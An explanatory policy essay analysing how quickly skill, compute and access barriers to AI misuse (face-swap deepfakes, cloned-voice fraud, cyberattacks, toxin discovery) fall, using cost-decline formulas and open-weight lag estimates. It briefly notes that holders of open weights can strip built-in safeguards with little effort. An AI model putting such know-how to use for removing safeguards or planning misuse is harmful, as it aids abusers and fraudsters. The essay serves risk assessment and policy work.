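# How quickly skill and compute barriers to generative misuse erode in practice

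## What the skill and compute barriers are

Generative misuse is harming others with AI that produces images, audio, video, text or code. Examples include fake nude pictures of real people, cloned voices in telephone fraud and malicious software. People also fear that AI could help with biological weapons. Some of these misuses require expertise or costly hardware, which keeps some people from attempting them. Safety plans sometimes rely on these barriers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, includes measures meant to ensure that severe harm still requires relatively large resources, even for attackers using AI.

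The skill and compute needed can fall a long way in a few years. In December 2019 the journalist Timothy B. Lee spent two weeks and $552 making one face-swapped video, in which one person's face replaces another's. The Daily Dot, an online news outlet, judged the result "far from convincing". Phone apps can now make a face-swapped picture from one photograph of the person and a second image to put the face into. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested 155 such apps and could use about half of them without paying. Their audit tested still pictures, which are easier to make than a video like Lee's, but *ALADDIN* (2026), a paper on a new face-swapping method, reports that publicly available tools already produce convincing swaps.

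### Skill, compute and access

A skill barrier is the expertise a person needs to succeed at a misuse. A compute barrier is the computing hardware the misuse requires, or the money to rent it. An access barrier is a restriction that the holder of a model or tool imposes, such as keeping the model private, refusing some requests, checking identities or charging a fee.

Copying a house key shows how the barriers differ. Someone with a file, a blank and enough practice can cut a key by hand for almost no money. A key-cutting machine costs more but takes much less skill to use. A locksmith has both the machine and the skill, so the customer needs only a few dollars, but the locksmith may refuse to copy certain keys without proof of ownership. People blocked by one barrier can try to get past another instead. A customer who is turned away can buy a machine, or learn to use a file if the machine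 is too expensive, so the refusal stops only people who will do neither.

Lee had to work the software and rent the hardware himself. The developer of a phone app handles both for its users, who face only an access barrier, perhaps a five-dollar fee or a filter that rejects nude images. Thirty of the 155 apps refused every test request from Daffalla and colleagues to put a clothed person's face on a nude body. Most of the rest refused none.

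The skill required is often mundane. In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023) asked university students to make a fake video of a consenting member of the research team. The main difficulties were finding the right tool and getting it to work. Many tools ran only on Windows or needed a particular kind of chip. Packaging research code as an installer, an app or a paid service removes these difficulties and requires no scientific advance.

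At least one legislature has written the skill barrier into law. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a Minnesota statute that forbids the operators of websites and software from letting users make fake nude images of identifiable people, but exempts services that require "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill by a human creator". The exemption makes sense only if a tool that few people can operate is less dangerous than one that almost anyone can use.

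Some expertise is tacit, meaning that people gain it by practice or from colleagues and written instructions do not convey it. A beginner can get the oven temperature from a recipe, for example, but has to learn by practice how the dough should feel. Tacit knowledge matters most where a misuse has a physical part. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) recounts how two researchers used drug-discovery software to search for poisons in 2021. A 2015 laptop produced a list of more than 40,000 candidate toxins within a few hours, so the compute barrier was close to nil. To cause harm, though, someone would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance and spread it, and cheaper computing does little to help with those steps.

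Researchers measure how far an AI tool lowers a skill barrier by its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the tool than with the alternatives they already had. If 10 of 100 beginners complete a task using a search engine and 30 of 100 complete it using an AI model, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that answers a dangerous question correctly may provide no uplift if a library book answers it equally well.

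### How models are made, run and passed on

A generative model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what the model produces in response to a request. During training, a computer works through a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Running the model means using the finished weights to produce a picture or a paragraph, and it costs far less than training it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) put the computing cost of training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at about $4.6 million. By 2023, according to Anderljung and Hazell, OpenAI was selling 750 words of output from a later model for $0.002.

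Both jobs normally run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once. For a model to run at a useful speed, its weights have to fit in the GPU's own memory. Ten billion weights at two bytes each take up 20 gigabytes. They fit on a 24-gigabyte card of the kind enthusiasts buy for home computers, but not on a 16-gigabyte card unless they are compressed first. Whether a person can run a model at all therefore tends to depend on memory, since a slower chip only makes the model take longer.

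Fine-tuning, which falls between training a model and running it, is a short extra round of training that adapts an existing model to a narrower purpose. It needs little data and modest hardware, and someone else has already paid for the expensive part, training the original model. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) examined thousands of downloadable models, each adapted to produce a particular person's likeness. Many of their makers reported using as few as 20 pictures, and one online tutorial advertised the job as 15 minutes' work with 24 gigabytes of GPU memory.

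That is possible because some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch requests, block some of them and ban users. Mai and colleagues note that developers of open-weight models can't see how people use them after download, and have to infer it from indirect signs such as download counts. Anderljung and Hazell found that people who hold the full weights can often switch off the safeguards inside the model, sometimes with trivial effort. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

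Publishing weights therefore removes the access barrier and lowers the compute barrier from the compute needed to train a model to the compute needed to run it. Developers can also release a model partially. *ALADDIN* makes its code and a detector for its fakes public, but provides the weights only to researchers who accept terms against impersonation and fraud. Anyone else can use the code but must still train the model.

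The open-weight lag is the time between a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It is a common measure of how long closed weights delay wider access to a capability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year in November 2025.

### Fixed capabilities and the frontier

The price of a fixed AI capability, meaning a set level of ability such as a face swap that fools a casual viewer, falls even while the price of the best current model climbs. Training costs at the frontier have risen steeply, and Pilz and colleagues cite a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. This rise doesn't mean that powerful AI is moving out of the reach of ordinary criminals, because better chips and training methods let small spenders match earlier models even as large spenders use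 them to build more capable ones.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that rules aimed at the frontier can focus on a few very large computing clusters, while rules aimed at a fixed capability have to cover more people each year. This is because a task that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer, and it gives defenders time to prepare.

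Most misuse requires a fixed level of capability, because the harm occurs once the output is good enough. A fake nude image humiliates its victim once classmates recognise the face, and a cloned voice works once a relative believes it. Further improvement adds little for the attacker. Pilz and colleagues describe the same pattern in ordinary products as a practical performance ceiling. For example, a voice control system that already recognises its short list of commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary.

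However, the threshold moves when the attacker faces a defender who also improves. A forged face must beat this year's detector to pass a bank's identity check, and malicious software must get into systems whose owners may be using frontier models to find and repair weaknesses. Toner accepts that frontier models can protect against older ones "to some extent in some cases", but would not rest a whole strategy on it. The falling price of last year's ability somewhat overstates the danger of these misuses, but not of harassment with fake images, because the victim has no detector to upgrade.

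### Three dates that people confuse

Claims about how fast a barrier fell often disagree because they measure the time between different events. The first demonstration shows that a capability exists, usually in a laboratory. The first public tool gives outsiders working software, though they may need programming ability and a good GPU to use it. The first no-skill service lets a person with a phone or a web browser get the result by uploading a picture.

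Face swapping shows how much the measured length of a barrier depends on the milestones chosen. Dmitri Bitouk and colleagues published a method for automatically replacing faces in photographs in 2008. The first tool to reach a wide public was code for fake videos, which a Reddit user released in late 2017. Until then, Fortune (2018) reported, the technology had belonged to academics and researchers. Simple phone apps followed within about two years. The barrier lasted nine years if measured from the 2008 method to the public code, but only about two if measured from the public code to the apps.

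Both figures are correct, but they measure different capabilities. The 2008 method worked on still photographs and the 2017 code on video. An app that needs no skill for one purpose may also be useless for another. Mehta and colleagues observed in 2023 that the most easily available early apps added preset audio, such as songs or film dialogue, to the swapped video. That is enough for a joke, but it doesn't let a user choose what a politician appears to say. Even in 2026, 50 of the 420 apps that Daffalla and colleagues collected would place a face only into images that the developer supplied.

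Barrier lifetime is the time from a capability's first demonstration until a specified kind of misuser can obtain it. It is measured from the same starting point for every kind of misuser, so it varies only with when each kind can obtain the capability.

### Three kinds of misuser

A casual misuser, such as a pupil who wants a fake nude image of a classmate, acts on a grudge or an impulse, with a phone and little patience. Daffalla and colleagues call attackers like this "UI-bound", meaning that they can do only what an app's buttons allow. They depend on ready-made tools, and many now exist. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report as finding that many tools for making harmful fakes are free or cheap and "require no technical expertise".

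Profit-seeking misusers, such as fraudsters, weigh the money and time needed to get past a barrier against what they expect to earn. A bill of several hundred dollars stops most pranksters, but it is a minor expense for a fraud that brings in thousands. Profit-seekers will also spend weeks learning a tool, or pay someone who already knows it. Some then sell access to others. The operator of an undressing app, which turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes, gets past the skill and compute barriers once and then sells access to customers who could not have done so themselves. The barriers for casual misusers can therefore fall suddenly once someone finds it profitable to serve them.

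Determined and well-funded misusers include governments and large terrorist organisations. They can hire specialists, buy hardware and wait. If a developer keeps its model's weights private, they may try to steal them. Pilz and colleagues raise the risk of such theft by competitors, states and major terrorist groups. An identity check that stops a teenager delays such a group, and may push it towards a route that nobody is monitoring.

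Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting access to toxin-predicting models may be worthwhile even if some attackers could train their own, because fewer people would be able to cause harm. How much this helps depends on the type of misuse. Stopping most offenders prevents most of the harm when each one harms only a few victims, as with fake nude images. But if a single attack could kill thousands, the few remaining attackers account for most of the risk, and safety depends on whether the need for tacit knowledge and physical materials still stops them once money and model access no longer do.

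How long skill and compute barriers last therefore depends on the user, the misuse and the quality required. "Anyone can make a deepfake now" is too vague about all three. A testable claim would include the number of years between the first demonstration of a still-image face swap good enough to fool an acquaintance and the day a casual misuser could get one on a phone.

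## A simple model of how long a barrier lasts

A barrier made of cost ends when the price of a capability drops to what a misuser can pay. Pilz and colleagues describe the process with a short equation. A developer invests i dollars in training a model. Hardware price-performance, f_h, converts those dollars into a number of calculations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the calculations into performance, p, such as accuracy on a test:

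p = f_a(f_h(i))

Training gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve. The number of calculations per dollar on GPUs used in machine learning research doubled about every two years. In image recognition, better algorithms halved the calculations needed for a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The two gains multiply, so they should cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold in four years. The recorded fall was slightly larger. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

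These improvements reduce the investment needed to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also increase the performance that a given investment buys, which the paper calls the performance effect.

### Who gets a dangerous capability first

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large AI developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. In their model, "Capability X" appears once an AI model passes a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches that level first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer's models are well beyond it. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first among a few developers with large budgets and later among people nobody monitors.

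Specialised models can be exceptions to this order. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-3. A small laboratory could afford a dangerous tool of that kind from the start.

Real budgets change, and the largest developers have increased theirs quickly. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) asked whether this would leave small developers behind permanently. They compared a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year. Better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold) together still multiply the small developer's effective computing by about 3.9 each year. The gap between the prediction errors of the two developers' models widens at first and then closes, because each further increase in computing improves the larger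 model by less.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, proved more generally that the small spender eventually catches up on any measure of performance with a ceiling, such as a success rate that can't exceed 100%. They apply this to harms that depend on a fixed threshold, such as reliably guiding a novice through the main steps of making a weapon. If only frontier developers can reach the threshold today, many small developers may reach it later. Other quantities that matter to an attacker, including the number of targets and the speed of an attack, have no obvious ceiling, and the big spender can stay ahead on these indefinitely.

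### The lifetime of a cost barrier

How much later depends on the size of the gap and the speed at which the price falls. Suppose a capability costs C when someone first demonstrates it, a misuser can pay B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After T years the cost is C / r^T. The barrier ends when that equals B, so r^T = C/B, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

T = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

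T is the barrier lifetime for misusers with budget B, provided that money is all they lack. For a capability that costs $1 million and a misuser who has $1,000, the gap is a thousandfold:

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Barrier lifetime (T) | What becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 7.5 years | Training a model |
| 5-fold | 4.3 years | Running a model |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | Training a model |
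| 13-fold | 2.7 years | Running a model |

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level falls by a factor of 2 to 50 each year. Both training rates lie within that range. One running rate is the low end of the range that *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found for benchmark tests. The other is the more recent estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

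A misuser who has to train a model pays the training price, while one who already has the weights pays only the running price. For a single fake picture, the running price may be below the misuser's budget from the first day, in which case the formula gives no delay. Running prices matter more for bulk misuse, such as a fraud that needs thousands of conversations.

Because the formula uses logarithms, a large error in the assumed budget changes the barrier's lifetime only moderately. If the misuser has $100 instead of $1,000, the barrier lasts 2.5 years longer at the slowest rate in the table and 11 months longer at the fastest. Uncertainty about r matters more. Across Epoch AI's range for training, a thousandfold gap lasts anywhere from less than two years to ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* implies about 20 months.

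By the same arithmetic, a policy that doubles the price of computing makes a barrier last about nine months longer if costs fall 2.5-fold a year, and about three months longer if they fall 13-fold. Fogelson and colleagues likewise conclude that restrictions on computing delay capabilities that have a ceiling but do not limit them permanently. Slowing the fall in costs gains more time than a one-off price increase. If a policy could cut r from 5 to 2.5, the thousandfold barrier would last about three years longer.

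The value of r also differs between developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual innovations from small models, retrained them, and added estimates from other research, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. Most of the rest came from changes that improve efficiency only when a great deal of computing is used. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year. With hardware also improving 1.4-fold a year, a thousandfold barrier would last about nine years for someone training a small model alone. Secrecy can slow small developers further. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023, as Pilz and colleagues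 note.

These estimates leave out most of the gains from better training data, including data that a larger model produces. In an example from Epoch AI's essay, DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. A small developer who can copy from a large one may therefore advance much faster than one who starts from nothing.

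### The cheapest route and the hardest step

Most misusers would never train a model. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3 for $4.6 million, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. If that decline continued, somebody with $1,000 could train an equivalent in about 2027. But in 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that scores well above GPT-3 on a broad exam, according to Epoch AI. People could therefore download a model with at least GPT-3's level of ability at least two years before the price trend would have let them train one for $1,000.

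The barrier to any one step of a misuse lasts until the first route past it opens. A person can train a model, download released weights, hire someone who has the skill or pay for a service. If training will take 7.5 years to become affordable but a developer releases suitable weights after one year, the barrier lasts one year for people with the hardware to run them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. A leak can open a route even sooner. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta's Llama model appeared online one week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

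Hiring works the same way for skill. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into company networks and sell the access. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) records that the top eight brokers account for 80% of all listings. A ransomware operator can buy access from them and pass it to an affiliate who could not have obtained it alone. A few skilled sellers are enough to let many buyers skip the break-in.

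A misuse usually has several steps, and it becomes possible only when all of them are. The barrier to each step lasts until the first way past it appears, and the barrier to the whole misuse lasts as long as the longest-lasting of these. In a telephone fraud with a cloned voice, for example, cheap software can supply the voice, but the fraudster still has to find a suitable victim and receive the money without being traced. Once cloning costs almost nothing, lowering its price further won't help anyone who can't receive the money untraced.

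Several moderately difficult steps can together form a large barrier. If an attack has five independent steps and a beginner has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If an AI tool makes one step certain, the chance rises to only about 6%. To succeed half the time overall, the beginner would need about an 87% chance at every step.

Help with the easier steps matters even less when one step is much harder than the rest. If four steps each have a 95% chance of success and the fifth has a 5% chance, the overall chance is about 4%, and perfect help with the four easy steps raises it only to 5%. Doubling the chance at the hard step would double the overall chance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* reports a related finding that large developers keep their advantage longer when a task needs more exam answers to be correct together.

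The 3% figure can be far too low for two reasons. First, the steps are often not independent, since a person who is good at one may be good at all of them. If half of beginners could do every step and the rest could do none, half would succeed. Second, people can try again. Someone who gets five attempts at each step, with a 50% chance each time, completes the whole attack about 85% of the time. The 3% figure fits best where a failure is expensive, attracts the police or goes unnoticed until the end.

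A test of one ability is therefore weak evidence about a whole attack unless that ability was the bottleneck. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes tracking how AI changes the cost of each stage of a cyberattack. Bernardi and colleagues describe a longer sequence in which a capability is developed, spreads and is used, causing an initial harm and then a wider impact. Cheaper AI makes the early steps easier, but defenders can still obstruct the later ones, for example by training staff to recognise fraudulent emails.

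### How many people a price fall admits

The formula gives a date for one budget, but the number of new misusers depends on how many people have roughly that budget. Suppose 1,000 people would make a certain kind of abusive fake if they could, and that one in 20 of them, at every budget, can get research code to run.

| Price | Can pay | Can pay and can run research code |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 1 |
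| $100 | 60 | 3 |
| $10 | 700 | 35 |
| $1 | 1,000 | 50 |

While only research code exists, a fall in price from $1,000 to $100 lets two more people use it, and a further fall to $10 lets in 32 more. If someone then packages the code as an app and still charges $10, the number of people who can use it rises from 35 to 700. A researcher who tracked only the price would miss this last increase, which is the largest.

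Skilled people may also have more money. If the 50 people who can run the code were also the 50 richest, all of them could take part at $100, and further price drops would add nobody until the app arrived. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a smooth fall in price can lead to a long period of little misuse followed by a sudden rise.

New misusers also differ in effectiveness. In an illustrative calculation for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes that AI draws less skilled people into elite computer intrusion and that most of them fail. It attributes $49.65 billion of additional harm to high-volume attacks by the two lowest tiers of attacker and $18 billion to elite intrusion. These figures rest on assumptions, not measured losses. The paper also allows that the volume of attacks may come to depend more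 on AI capability than on the number of attackers, because one person could direct many automated attempts, in which case counting people would understate the change.

### Whether motive is the real limit

The invented population starts with 1,000 people who already want to cause harm. In reality there may be few such people, and most of them may already have the means. If so, cheaper AI changes little, because everyone else lacks a motive. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a model's capability doesn't determine how much criminals will use it. It suggests that language models' ability to write convincing text may affect phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) less than capability tests imply. But it also expects easier techniques to bring in less sophisticated attackers in some cases.

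Experts consulted for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* disagreed about how AI would affect ransomware. Some emphasised that a gang benefits from a name victims recognise as a credible threat, which a newcomer with a good AI model lacks. Others thought existing groups might turn to more extortion or to smaller companies even if no new groups appeared. Misuse would then grow without any change in the number of people with a motive.

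When one attack could kill thousands, the risk is serious even if very few people want to carry one out. Suppose cheaper AI enables ten million people to attempt the five-step attack described above, and only one in a million wants to. If those ten people all try, each with about a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27%.

Motive may also grow as the required effort falls. A pupil who would never spend two weeks making a fake picture of a classmate might do it in a minute with a phone app, and might not have thought of it before seeing the app. Treating motive as fixed therefore probably understates the effect of packaging.

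The best test would compare similar places where a service that requires no skill arrived at different times. If offences rise in each place soon after the service arrives, a lack of means was holding people back. If they rise everywhere at once, a change in attitudes or reporting is more likely. Investigators could also check whether new offenders already had the skill and money that the misuse once required. If most did, a falling barrier can't explain why they started. Closing a service would give further evidence, if researchers checked whether its users had moved to another one.

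Totals alone are harder to interpret. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) links to an Epoch AI analysis, which the link describes as showing that cyber incidents have stayed flat since Claude Fable 5, a recent Anthropic model. If the motive objection is right, the count should be flat, but better defences, unreported attacks or a delay before criminals adopt new tools could also keep it flat.

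## How fast the price of a given AI capability falls

Published estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from less than twofold to nearly 60-fold a year. A thousandfold cost barrier would last more than 13 years at the slowest rate and less than two at the fastest. The estimates differ mainly because researchers measure different costs. Some track the cost of training a model and others the cost of running one. Some also count only the cheapest model that passes a test, while others count every model on sale.

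### Training a model

The simple comparison that covers the longest period is for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts the original training cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's AI chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, a model trained with Karpathy's open project, nanochat, beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after three hours of training on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a cost of about $73. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, because the run was 55 times shorter and each hour cost about a tenth as much.

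Both figures include the cost of the chips for one successful run but not the cost of the research behind it. Many of nanochat's improvements came from another public project, so anyone who repeats the $73 run gets that work for free.

Epoch AI's estimate for more recent models is faster. It holds that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Its researchers treat a model's capability score, C, as depending on the logarithm of its training compute, F, and on the quality of its algorithms, b:

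C = k log(F) + b

They estimate k from families of models that share a recipe but differ in size. They then use k to work out b for every other model from its score and compute, and the yearly rise in b gives the saving in compute. The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama. The sixfold saving is in the number of calculations. If a dollar also buys 1.4 times as many calculations each year, the dollar cost falls more than eightfold a year.

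Image generators have become cheaper to train too. *PixArt-α* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of training its generator at $28,400, against $320,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open-weight generator from 2022. *Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a generator trained for $1,890. The training method hides most of each picture from the model for most of the training, which reduces the calculations per step, and some of the 37 million training pictures came from other generators. The three generators differ in quality, so the 170-fold fall in cost from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the $1,890 generator does not measure how fast the price of a fixed capability fell. Few misusers would need to pay even $1,890, because they can fine-tune a generator that someone else has released.

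### The dispute over faster estimates

The 60-fold figure comes from a more direct method. An analyst chose several scores on an index of ten tests and, for each score, fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and nearly 60-fold a year in a weighted average. The rates at individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which a critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable.

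The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe the developers of both models used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make almost any later model look like a large improvement. But when the analyst removed both models, the average fell only to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

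Two other objections still stand: developers may have trained newer models more closely to the tests, and many newer models reason at length before they answer, which moves part of the cost from training to running. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, outperformed a Qwen model from seven and a half months earlier with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote much longer answers.

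The analyst and the critic ended up with similar forecasts of how far the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model, would fall within a year. The analyst predicted 20-fold and the critic about 13-fold, and both gave ranges wide enough to include Epoch AI's sixfold figure. Part of their disagreement was about whether compute reductions from training on a larger model's output count as algorithmic progress. A misuser benefits either way, so the GPT-2 series is the better guide only for someone who has no larger model whose output they can train on.

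### Running a model

Companies that run models for customers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A newer model may have a lower price per token and still cost more to use, because it uses more tokens. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated what each model cost to run on a whole test. They collected each model's lowest token prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to October 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens the model had used on the test. They dropped every model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, and estimated how the price of a given score changed over time.

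The price of a given AI capability can fall because sellers accept smaller profits, chips improve or algorithms improve. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the paper looks only at open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the hardware. It then divides out the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year. On a science exam, for example, the price for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware accounts for a factor of 1.43, which leaves a factor of about 3.2 (4.6 / 1.43) for algorithms.

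| Test | All models, yearly fall | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | too few models | too few models |

The 90% confidence interval for the science exam runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, and the one for software repair includes the possibility of no fall at all. The result also depends on comparing only the best-value models. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell 1.2-fold a year.

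Roodman and Bye also tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 13-fold a year on average, with falls of 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full study, gives the same average as a fall of about 47% a quarter since 2023.

### Why one test can fall faster than the average

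The price in Roodman and Bye's own example fell far faster than their average. In January 2025, a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year.

The measured rate of decline depends largely on the starting date. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors offer it too. A series that begins when a score is new therefore includes the steepest part of the fall. The rate also varies with difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of science scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Prices measured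 on a single test also fall in jumps, because the recorded price changes only when a cheaper model reaches the chosen score.

Because the price decline is slowing, assuming a steady rate would overstate how long a small cost barrier lasts and understate how long a very large one does. If the rate declined evenly from the first of Roodman and Bye's figures to the second, the price would fall about 350-fold in two years, compared with 169-fold at a steady 13-fold a year. But a misuser who then needed the price to fall another tenfold would wait about 18 months instead of 11.

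Studies of the whole market find much slower price declines than studies of the best-value models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model to estimate how the price of a given capability changed across all the models on sale. The price per token fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of the change came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models arrived, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which gives more weight to the most-used models and adjusts for speed and other features, finds a fall of about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold, between February 2024 and October 2026.

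In both studies, the list price of an existing model changes little, and the savings come from new models. A misuser who can switch models should therefore see prices fall at roughly the rates for the cheapest capable model, while one who depends on a particular model may see hardly any fall. Zhu's data cover text and code but not images, audio or video, so the result can't be extended to fake pictures or cloned voices.

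### From the frontier to open weights

A misuser who wants to avoid a developer's monitoring has to wait for open weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this wait using a general index of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight release, Raschka counted the days between when a publicly available closed model first scored as high and when the open weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. By December 3, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

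Other leading releases since 2024 had larger gaps at release, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon Ergo. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the releases lag further behind what laboratories can do than behind what they sell.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could. The length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so that gap equals about 4.4 months of progress.

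The lag tends to be longer for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and on multi-step attacks on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model in July 2026, GLM-5.2, was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven on the network attacks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests.

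A single model's measured lag can depend on the type of test. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes British and American government tests in which it fell far short of the leading models at offensive cyber tasks. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot released the K3.1 Pro weights in November, so the lag on those networks was about five months, more than twice Raschka's 64 days.

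A general index combines many abilities, so an open-weight developer can score well on it without being strong at long attacks. A network attack also tests whether a model can keep to a plan over many steps, and AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they failed to keep to the plan. It treats its network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly.

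Trends in the lag are harder to establish than its present size. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models from different years on one set of tests, because every test reflects the period in which it was made. AISI's figures partly avoid this problem because each compares models only a few months apart. They suggest that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 and has stayed about the same since.

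### From the frontier to one graphics card

Many open-weight models are far too large to run at home. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which at two bytes each need more than 90 times the memory of a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Someone without that much hardware can rent it or pay a company that already hosts the model, but that company may keep records or refuse customers.

People who want to use only their own graphics card have to wait for a smaller model with the same ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that this takes roughly 6 to 12 months. It compared the dates on which frontier models and the best open models for one consumer card reached similar results on two exams (GPQA and MMLU), on Artificial Analysis's index, and on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. This lag is longer than the ordinary open-weight lag because developers also need time to fit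 the ability into a smaller model.

Exam scores probably overstate what small models can do. Developers can train them on the kinds of question that exams ask, and a model that does well on short questions may still fail at a long task. The estimate of 6 to 12 months is therefore fair for answering questions or writing a message, but perhaps too short for a cyberattack that takes a model hundreds of steps.

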